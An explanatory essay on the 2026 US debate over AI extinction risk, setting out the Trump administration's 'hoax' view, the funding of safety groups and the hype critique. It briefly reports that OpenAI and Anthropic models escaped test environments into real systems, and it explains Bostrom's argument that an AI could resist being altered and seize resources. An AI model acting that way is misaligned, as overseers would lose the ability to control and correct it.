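# Why the public debate on AI risk splits between those who call it a hoax and those who want strong global regulation

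## What the two sides are arguing about and how the quarrel grew

The debate on AI risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction, and what governments and companies should do about it. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about this for years with little outside attention, until it became an issue in American national politics in September 2026. President Donald Trump calls the warnings a hoax. A loose group of researchers, legislators and heads of AI companies opposes him. Their proposals range from slowing development to banning it permanently, in some cases under an international agreement.

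### The week of 8 September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, posted on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, the companies that make ChatGPT and Claude. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

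The posts gained much of their force from a reply by someone who had not resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to keep acting on human intentions and values as it grows more capable. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for ...", which was arguably more awkward for his employer than the number. He was speaking for himself. Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* points out that Anthropic has not adopted the figure, and Hubinger later added that the risk from existing models is low.

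Better-known researchers then backed the two men. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

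Over the weekend Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, joined in, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly voiced support. Trump answered on Monday 14 September in a series of posts, and then in a live phone call to the stage of a technology conference in Los Angeles. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump told the audience fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax".

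The British magazine Prospect found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had set all this off, since nothing Coxon said was new. It guessed that unease had been building for a long time and that the posts finally triggered a reaction. Two disclosures that summer probably contributed too. About a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, which must have made a warning about machines escaping human control sound less abstract.

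### What people fear

Amodei's essay lists three kinds of danger: people losing control of AI systems, people misusing them for cyberattacks or bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. The argument about extinction concerns the first two.

Misuse is the easier risk to picture. A person or a government wants to do harm, and an AI system supplies skill that they lack, for instance in designing a virus or breaking into a power company's computers. The problem is that the system does what its user asks, so safeguards aim at the user. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, watches for suspicious accounts or limits access.

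Humans could lose control of an AI even if nobody intended harm. Engineers train an AI model by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than by writing its aims line by line. The model may learn an aim that produces the rewarded behaviour during training but something else in new circumstances. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* why this could be lethal in a very capable machine. He argued that intelligence does not bring human values with it, so a machine could be brilliant at pursuing an aim that no sane person would choose. Almost any aim is also easier to achieve if the machine keeps running, gathers resources and stops people from altering it. His best-known example is an AI with the task of making paperclips, which turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. It does this because humans are in the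 way, without hating anyone.

A third idea is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. Companies already do a limited version of this, with models writing much of the code that goes into their successors. If models did all the work, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, but people would still need about as long to examine each one. Coxon fears this kind of progress. In a television interview quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he said that there is no risk of extinction now, because current models are "not intelligent enough to outsmart us", but that he was worried about what comes after them. Because he concedes that current models don't pose this risk, the two sides disagree mainly about machines that nobody has built.

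Some terms in the debate have narrower meanings than they seem. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Such a loss would include a world in which everyone lives but machines permanently make all the decisions. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them.

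Superintelligence is harder to define. Researchers generally use the word for AI that far exceeds the best human minds across nearly all fields, and they disagree on whether or when it will exist. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence that defines it more broadly. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the bill covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system could meet the second condition without being better than people at most things. Trump, meanwhile, uses "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. He has ordered the executive branch to use it in official communications, and in late November he said that the chair of the Securities and Exchange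 Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would make it mandatory, as Kommersant's *Трамп потребовал сделать термин «сверхинтеллект» обязательным к использованию* reported. So an American official who praises super intelligence may be talking about an ordinary chatbot, which is not what Sanders means by the word.

The probabilities quoted in the debate refer to different events and periods. Hubinger put the chance that all humans die within ten years at more than 10%. GZERO Media, the outlet of the political scientist Ian Bremmer, reported this as "somewhere around a 10% chance", which turns a minimum into a best guess. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human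 AI is about 50%. Hinton's figure, as Sanders later cited it in the Senate, is 10 to 20% over a few decades. Christiano was talking about loss of control, which people might survive. Each figure is one person's judgement, since there are no past cases to derive it from. The figures are good evidence that people who know the technology well take the possibility seriously, but the gap between 10% and 50% suggests that this knowledge does not tell anyone how large the risk is.

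### From a philosopher's book to government policy

Bostrom's book brought these arguments to general readers in 2014, and the physicist Stephen Hawking drew more attention to them by supporting them publicly. For most of the following decade, only a minority of people took an interest, partly because AI was plainly unimpressive outside narrow tasks such as board games.

ChatGPT changed that when OpenAI released it in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory paused, although the signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, and Musk, who started his own AI company the same year.

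Two months later, in May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence which holds that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Its brevity helped, because it left out any remedy that might have put people off. The March letter had demanded a particular remedy and lost everyone who disliked it, but people who wanted a ban and people who wanted to build the technology first could both sign the May statement. Three years later, those signatories disagree about nearly everything else.

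Governments responded at first. In November 2023, Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most advanced models might cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test such models.

The US and British governments put less emphasis on AI safety in 2025. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI, and the United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month. In July, the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*.

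The people most worried about AI were moving in the opposite direction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has worked on the problem since long before chatbots, had given up on moderate language. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states its researchers' view that building smarter-than-human AI this decade would bring "an unprecedented catastrophe", and that such AI might be only a year or two away. In 2025 the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By the time Coxon resigned, the views of the most worried people and the American government had been diverging for well over a year.

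### Four questions that people answer as one

Is the danger real? Are the people who warn of it sincere? Should anyone restrain the development of AI? And if so, who?

Trump answers all of these questions together. He says the danger is false, the people who warn of it belong to a conspiracy, and AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president. Sanders gives the opposite answers. He says the danger is real, the industry's own people admit it, and Congress must stop the most advanced work and create a federal department to police the rest. Each set of answers feels like one belief because whoever accepts the first finds the others easy to accept. Yet no answer follows from another, and many people in the debate combine them differently.

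Coxon told the news site Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months, while employees must stay for six before they own their shares, so he left with nothing to gain from a higher share price. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports this, and also his less noticed admission that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but feared what the pressure to win would do later. Giving up the shares is fairly strong evidence that he is sincere. It is not evidence that he is right, and it is little help in judging the sincerity of executives who still hold their shares.

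A warning can also be self-serving and partly true. GZERO Media's commentary describes the extinction story as vague and doubtful, and argues that AI companies exaggerate, sometimes deliberately, to help raise money from investors. But it also argues that the lesser dangers are serious enough to require an independent international body for AI, something like a global central bank. The commentary therefore agrees with Trump about extinction, and in part about the motives of those who predict it, but supports the kind of institution he rejects.

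Prospect, which is further left, reaches a similar conclusion. It regards human extinction by AI as a myth with a long literary history, and it supports regulation because of harms that already exist, including lost jobs, stolen creative work and the concentration of power in a few companies. Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science policy at University College London, tells the magazine that rules written around a "future fantasy" would neglect "the technology in front of us". He sees the extinction warnings as an obstacle to good regulation, which is nearly the opposite of Trump's complaint that they are a pretext for regulation.

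Other people accept the danger but reject a global regulator. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a failure to control superintelligent machines could be catastrophic. He also dismissed an international safety treaty as fanciful, reasoning that any government that understood the technology well enough to fear it would also understand how much power it offered. He proposed that the United States build superintelligence first, in a project under government direction, and use its lead to buy time for safety work.

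People disagree even about a purely national regulator. When Amodei asked Congress in November for a legal speed limit on self-improving AI, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that the plan covers at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reproduces his argument. Someone could agree with it and still believe everything Coxon wrote.

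People who agree that AI is dangerous and that restraint is needed still disagree about how much. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has compared the industry to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says that Amodei proposes to ease off the accelerator when the only sane course is to stop the car.

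Refuting the extinction argument therefore does not refute the case for regulating AI, and proof that the danger is real would not settle whether an international agency could do anything about it. Much of the heated argument in September came from people who attacked an answer to one of these questions and thought they had settled another.

### The White House accord and the warnings of November

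On 29 September, fifteen days after his "hoax" posts, Trump signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The signatories promised internal and external reviews of their technology. The promise is voluntary, as NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* notes, and no law enforces it. The accord therefore leaves the companies to restrain themselves, with some outside review. A president who thought the whole subject was a fraud would have had little reason to ask for outside reviews, so the signing suggests that Trump's position was more flexible than his posts. But signing required little of him, because the accord gave no agency any new power.

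AI development did not slow in the autumn. Google alone released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. On 20 November Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 160 years. According to Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*, *Scientific American* reported that independent mathematicians considered the proof almost certainly valid. Other accounts stressed that the checking was not finished.

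The claim prompted an unexpected warning from Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, whose founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had shown little enthusiasm in September for an industry-wide slowdown. On 22 November Wang wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that what people do over the next year will shape the world that follows. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits, or of a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him at length, including his criticism of the "lazy" assumption within the industry that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task left is to make it safe.

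Wang argues that if a model can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and AI research is intellectually much easier than that, then models will soon automate AI research and improve themselves. The weak point is the claim that AI research is easier, because a computer can check a proof line by line, whereas a research programme depends on slow, expensive experiments and on judging which are worth running. Wang himself lists experimentation among the remaining gaps. So the proof, if it stands, is better evidence of how capable models have become than of how soon they will do AI research without people.

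It is also unclear what Wang wants done. He called on the whole industry to leave its "default path". In a second post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he cited Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model and its part in the White House accord as signs of good leadership. Free Press Journal notes that he did not say whether Meta is on the default path.

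Company heads issued two more warnings on 30 November. Amodei published a sequel to his September essay, disclosing that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes ..." (quoted in *Call Me A Radical*, Phillips 2026). The next day Jeff Bezos unveiled a large new Amazon model that anyone can download and modify, so the company will find it very hard to withdraw.

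On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. He said he was no expert but listened to experts, and he named Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Musk. He and the company heads still remain far apart. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* contrasts the permanent limit he wants on machine intelligence with the approach OpenAI has described, which is to raise the limit step by step as safety methods improve. Sanders's bill is unlikely to pass in the present Congress, and he intends to reintroduce it when the new one convenes in January.

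## The view that AI risk warnings are a political hoax

Trump wrote at least five posts about AI on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay appeared. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports that in the first he listed the idea of AI destroying humanity among the "HOAXES and SCAMS" that America had endured, along with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He later called himself the "Hoax Buster" and wrote that this hoax was "even wilder" than the Russian one or the "Global Warming Scam". In a passage reproduced in Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*, he wrote that the people who warn about AI and complain about data centres are the same people who said climate change would extinguish the world, and that Americans would soon find out that "they're working for people" who do not have the country's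 interests in mind. He did not say who those people were. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes another post, in which he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that makes only China happy. In another, quoted in The Independent's *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’*, he told "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware.

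Trump uses the word "hoax" loosely. Basu points out that he has also applied it to the Epstein files and to complaints about the cost of living. The next day Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, tried to explain to reporters what the president meant. Johnson described a familiar pattern in which somebody creates a catastrophe and the media get worked up. He said the hoax was the prediction that follows, that we will all be dead in ten years. A person could believe that forecast is wrong without accusing anyone, whereas Trump also alleged traitors and hidden paymasters, so Johnson softened the president's claim a good deal.

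### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who ran White House AI policy until March 2026, makes a more careful case. He set out much of it in May 2025 on the All-In Podcast, which he co-hosts, in the episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*. He conceded that superintelligence beyond human control and widespread job loss are legitimate worries, but complained that people had hyped them far beyond the evidence.

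Sacks said that most of the organisations that warn about AI depend on a single funder, Open Philanthropy, and called them "fronts" for a single ideology. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funds Open Philanthropy, which is part of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement some of whose members work on existential risk. Sacks noted that Holden Karnofsky, who set up Open Philanthropy for Moskovitz, is married to Amodei's sister, a co-founder of Anthropic. He said the network's aim was "global AI governance", meaning international control over computing power and the models that run on it. By November he was calling the network the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

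Sacks has done the most to build the case against the "doomers," but he too fears that humans could lose control of AI. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as saying that his "biggest worry" is a company training a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He called this a recipe for Frankenstein. *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, a long and mostly scathing reply to the podcast, credits the hosts with agreeing repeatedly that the existential risk is real.

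Dragu (2026), in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, asks whether a decade of warnings is an excuse for global control. His magazine, *The New American*, belongs to the John Birch Society, which has campaigned against world government since the 1950s. PJ Media's *Welcome to the Age of Psyops* (2026) describes the support Amodei received within days from rival company heads and leading Democrats as "anything but organic", but notes that many Republicans supported him too.

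Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Earlier predictions of catastrophe failed.
2. A small network of donors pays for the present ones.
3. The remedy would give power to the people who propose it.
4. Therefore the warnings are manufactured.

The conclusion that the warnings are a hoax doesn't strictly follow, since all three premises could be true of a warning that was also correct. The argument is better read as a claim that fabrication is the best explanation when a prediction is probably false, somebody funds it, and somebody gains from it. It therefore depends mostly on the first premise, that the prediction is probably false.

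### The record of earlier warnings

Many confident predictions of disaster have failed. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the *New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964, and that writers in the early 1970s thought the earth could not sustain four billion people, though it now holds eight billion. The commentary describes fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics, all of which proved wrong.

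However, its list strangely includes a pundit's 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people in a short time. CSIS objects that Covid killed seven million over three years. The pundit overestimated the death toll, but a deadly pandemic did arrive within a year or so. If that counts as a false alarm, so would a warning that AI will kill everyone, even if AI went on to kill a few million people.

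The climate comparison has a similar weakness. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* argues that activists predicted dates for an ice-free Arctic and drowned cities, and that "the dates passed, but the demands did not recede". Some activists did do this. But climate science's central projection was that the planet would warm as carbon dioxide accumulated, and it has warmed, roughly in line with mainstream models. The record therefore gives a reason to distrust dated predictions of the end of the world, including Coxon's, but much less reason to distrust the field whose findings the activists exaggerated. The newsletter names one of Trump's "same people", the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But Hinton and Bengio, whose signatures gave that statement its authority, are known for their work in computer science.

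People mean different things when they compare AI with Covid. The Cannon Online compares a widely read essay on AI and jobs to articles from early 2020 in which Italians warned Americans that a disaster was about to reach them. The tone is similar, but the Italians were right, and more than a million Americans later died. Other writers focus more on officials than on the virus. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* complains that the experts who want to oversee AI handled the pandemic and the financial crisis badly. Bate, in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, recalls that people once feared railways would cause mental breakdowns, and asks whether modern institutions can manage uncertainty without making it worse.

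That last question is worth asking even if the danger is real. A person can think that governments overreached in 2020 without thinking the virus was harmless. Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, is closer to this position than his title suggests. He warns against rushed regulation and argues that existing laws, with some modifications, can deal with AI's dangers. He describes AI as a collection of tools with particular uses in medicine, commerce or defence, and says each use is best regulated separately. He cites Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden and has pointed out that no law exempts AI, though she also supports new rules alongside the old ones. Lind makes a serious argument about how to respond to AI's dangers, and calling the warnings a hoax does not strengthen it.

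Sacks points to a failed prediction about AI itself, which would be more telling than any of these. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported his argument that the "doomer" story had one leading model suddenly improving itself and leaving all the others behind, whereas the top models had clustered together. This counts against a scenario popular in Bostrom's day. It counts less against current warnings, because several companies with similarly capable models could still each lose control of one, and because the predicted leap depended on full recursive self-improvement, which nobody had achieved at the time.

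One of the best versions of the whole premise comes from *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, published on the effective altruism movement's own forum. It cites Philip Tetlock's research, which found that experts tend to overestimate risks from their own field and that forecasts quickly become less accurate as they reach further ahead. It adds that human extinction has a base rate of zero, meaning it has never happened. The base rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Tetlock's findings are a sound reason to lower Hubinger's 10% estimate somewhat, but not to zero.

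Fears of extinction do come in waves. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* describes them as brief spikes that follow rapid changes in science and politics, and identifies a major one in the 1920s. Someone who dismissed those fears in 1925 would have been right about the next ten years, but by 1945 physicists had built the atomic bomb.

### Who pays for the warnings

The second premise is the best documented. Much of the evidence comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology and media researcher who has spent years mapping the organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she traces hundreds of them to Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the FTX cryptocurrency exchange and was later imprisoned for fraud. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine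 dislike*, adds Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum cryptocurrency, and cites Weiss-Blatt's estimate that such donors have given more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest.

Estimates of the total funding vary. One article on Weiss-Blatt's publication list puts it at half a billion dollars, while the All-In hosts, citing her work, spoke of $1.6 billion. Another title on the list concerns a single $665 million cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute, though the paper value of a cryptocurrency can differ greatly from what a seller gets for it. According to the machine-compiled Longterm Wiki, Tallinn has distributed $141 million through his Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019, but this figure needs checking against the fund's own accounts.

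How the money is spent matters more than the exact sum. Weiss-Blatt's map includes university laboratories and blogs as well as campaign groups, and her total of a billion covers efforts to study the risk or reduce it. Both a grant to a computer scientist who tests whether a model deceives its users and a grant for a publicity campaign count towards that total. The figure is therefore not the price of an advertising campaign, though Sacks more or less treats it as one when he speaks of "propaganda money".

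Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it thinks technology has greatly improved human life, that AI could do the same, and that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks. By the following spring it had renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Moskovitz and Tallinn had both been early investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving declined to comment to the newspaper, and Tallinn did not reply. Anthropic responds to the charge that it promotes rules that favour it by saying that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including Anthropic.

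Sacks also claims that the money worked, citing a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% of Americans. But China and the United States differ in many ways besides Moskovitz's grants, including how free their newspapers are. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a well-known newsletter on effective altruism, made a sharper objection to Roytburg. He said that most people's fears about AI are about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the risks the billionaires talk about. If a billion dollars of propaganda about extinction had formed American opinion, extinction should be among people's main fears.

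The larger problem with treating the funding as evidence of a hoax is that donors would pay people to spread the warnings whether they had invented the danger or sincerely believed in it. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), a hostile essay, argues that the "doomers" inspired the founding of OpenAI and other laboratories by insisting that superintelligence was possible and supremely powerful. If so, the belief is older than most of the industry that now supposedly profits from it.

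### Who would gain power

People who call AI risk warnings a hoax disagree about who would benefit from regulation. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it sought rules that would protect it from smaller rivals. Each man could be right about a different law, since harsh rules might ruin a company that mild ones would protect. But they can't both be right about the motive, because if Trump is correct that regulation would bankrupt the companies, greed does not explain why their leaders are asking for it.

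In other versions of the premise, governments or international bodies gain the power. That part is true in a plain sense, because binding international rules need someone to enforce them. Sacks says the Biden administration pursued much the same programme as the donors, through its executive order, its export licences for AI chips and its safety institute, and that several of Biden's most powerful staff now work at Anthropic. These are fair grounds for asking how the policy came about. They show that officials and donors agreed, and perhaps that they recruited one another.

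David Friedberg, another of the podcast's hosts, gave an explanation that doesn't require a plot. He said that big changes leave a vacuum, and that people who consider themselves wiser or more moral than others rush to fill it, using fear to gain influence. This happens often enough in politics that we should expect some of it in the AI debate. But the explanation fits sincere people at least as well as frauds, and a sincere person who likes having authority may still be right about the danger.

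### What would make it a conspiracy

Well-funded groups lobby on all kinds of subjects, and voters may dislike the policies they promote without suspecting a conspiracy. For an accusation of conspiracy to hold, the participants must be hiding something important, such as who is paying them or what they really believe. They must also be following a common plan, not just agreeing because they have read the same books. And the accuser should be able to name evidence that would clear them, because an accusation that no evidence could refute is uninformative.

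The so-called "Doomer Industrial Complex" operates too openly to fit the idea of a secret conspiracy well. The field publishes a directory, *Map of AI Safety v2*, that sorts its organisations into sixteen categories, including "Advocacy" and "Funding". *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* describes an attempt in spring 2026 to find every such organisation and estimate its staff and spending, almost entirely from public information. Even *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, an accusatory article from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, says its cleanest evidence comes from the groups' own websites and tax filings.

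The claim that AI risk groups coordinate their warnings has more support. Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* notes that the Future of Life Institute gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among people concerned with existential risk. That is funding for coordination, and it is reasonable to keep it in mind when several of these groups use the same phrase in a week. However, the movement still seems divided. Roytburg reports that some organisations linked to effective altruism want heavy regulation or a pause, while Open Philanthropy takes a more technical approach and funds alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the movement's money therefore goes to companies that other parts of the movement want to stop.

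It is harder to say whether any evidence could clear AI companies of staging the alarm. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that almost every version of the industry's pitch sounds suspicious. If a company says its future models may be dangerous, people ask why it is racing to build them, but if it said nothing, it would seem to be hiding the danger. Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* says that AI companies discourage their employees from discussing existential risk, mostly through cultural pressure, and that the most worried employees keep resigning so they can talk. Zvi is a committed advocate of restraint, but this ought to count as evidence against the hoax claim, since a company orchestrating the alarm would have little reason to discourage such discussion. Anyone who thinks the resignations are also staged should explain how a genuine one would differ.

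### The "psyop" of 9 September

After Jacob Coxon's posts spread, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that this was a psyop (a covert psychological operation to manipulate what people think) tied to the coming elections and the growing threat from open-source AI. *Le tweet de Jacob Coxon, une vaste opération de manipulation ?*, an article in the French magazine L'ADN, goes through his evidence.

The *Wall Street Journal* published an article within hours of the posts, and Sacks said an acquaintance had seen it online 18 minutes before the posts appeared. Nobody can check this now because the newspaper has updated the article. On the same day, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns of similar dangers, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast. Tallinn was among the first to share the posts, along with people from two groups that campaign for AI regulation, and Hubinger endorsed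 them in less than two hours. Musk also said he did not believe a post from a new and almost inactive account had ever spread so widely.

Some of this may well reflect planning. A person about to accuse two of the world's most valuable companies would be sensible to brief a newspaper first, and reporters routinely agree to hold such a story until a set time. If Coxon did that, the timing has an ordinary explanation. Sharing posts they agree with is also part of campaigners' work. Sacks's list contains no payments, shared script or signs of fake accounts, and L'ADN reports that no independent inquiry has established an operation. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* objects that if a campaign could buy 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a much better image.

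### Hidden campaigning by the industry's allies

Supporters of regulation often say that their opponents simply hold the views they are paid to hold, and that charge should face the same test. In this case, there is documented evidence of secrecy. Build American AI is a political non-profit linked to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections) backed by people in the AI industry. According to Obsolete, marketing agencies working for the non-profit offered influencers sums such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. The journalist Taylor Lorenz learned of the scheme when an agency tried to recruit her. A watchdog also caught a contractor for the group using AI-generated "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had used the platform without its knowledge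 and that it had ended the relationship.

Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, went on to link Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be enemies. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other belonged to "Jonathan Doomer", who claimed to have quit his job to warn people about AI and posted violent material, including a picture of an assault rifle. Both accounts began posting about AI on the same day in October 2025. If the link is right, somebody on the industry's side invented an AI alarmist for the public to dislike, which is closer to a literal hoax than anything on Sacks's list.

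However, the evidence concerns particular organisations and accounts, and does not show that opponents of regulation in general are paid to say what they say. Lind's reasons, for example, are legal ones, and readers can judge them without knowing who funds him. The evidence shows that one campaign used concealment, but it does not settle whether regulation is a good idea, just as Moskovitz's grants do not settle whether AI is dangerous.

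### How independent the warnings are

The funding does affect how the warnings should be counted. The newsletter Amuse on X describes the mechanism well, calling it "selection power". Donors never have to edit a sentence, because they can learn a writer's disposition before choosing whom to fund. The newsletter's main example is the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI with money from Coefficient Giving. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* calculates from the center's published figures that it pays more than $7,600 per article on average, with some grants as high as $20,000.

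Donor funding can shape coverage without anyone lying. It gives reporters who already think AI is dangerous time to write about it, while those who find the subject overblown write about something else. Readers may then take articles by different people in different newspapers for independent judgements, even though the same donor supported several of them. Similarly, when ten organisations that share a funder sign the same letter, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten unconnected organisations.

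Money is only part of this. Axios describes the typical Anthropic employee as spending all day watching models improve, then nights and weekends discussing with similar people whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humankind. Someone who lives like that is very probably sincere about the danger. But he also formed his opinion among people who already shared it, so each additional colleague who agrees with Hubinger adds less evidence than the one before.

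## The view that AI companies promote the warnings for their own benefit

Many people who want far stricter regulation of AI also distrust the extinction warnings. They think AI companies encourage talk of catastrophe because it is good for business. This hype claim is easy to confuse with the hoax claim, since in both somebody gains from frightening the public. But Trump and Sacks accuse donors, campaigners and officials of using fear to take control of the AI industry, while people who make the hype claim accuse the industry itself and worry that it will escape control.

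Most people who hold this view are academics, journalists and campaigners. Philip Ball, a science writer whose essay in Prospect calls extinction by AI a myth, is fairly typical. He thinks AI does real harm now and could do worse in malicious hands, perhaps by helping somebody build a bioweapon. But he objects that technology companies have taught the public to see their founders as brilliant men (he notes that it is always men) whose inventions nobody else can understand. Warnings about how dangerous AI is then flatter the founders, because they imply that its makers are geniuses.

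Ball quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of the claims companies make about language models, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball explains that journalists listen in awe to anyone from the industry, whether enthusiastic or terrified, and label everyone else "sceptics". He thinks enthusiasts and "doomers" are less opposed than they look, since both tell the public that the technology is awesomely powerful.

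The American technology journalist Karl Bode is angrier in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), where he calls the worried researchers "overpaid young gentlemen from IT" frightened by their own card tricks. The article appeared on 14 September, the day of Trump's "hoax" posts, and Bode agrees with Trump that the extinction story is baseless. But he thinks the story hides a deadlier problem because America's public-interest regulators no longer work. He wants to hear more about corruption, deregulation and companies that use software to deny people health care.

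The researchers' argument does not depend on software becoming aware, though Bode describes them as afraid that it will gain human-level awareness and then kill everyone. Bostrom's paperclip machine is dangerous because it is capable and has the wrong goal, whether or not it is aware of anything. Bode may well be right that no software is conscious, but that does not address their argument.

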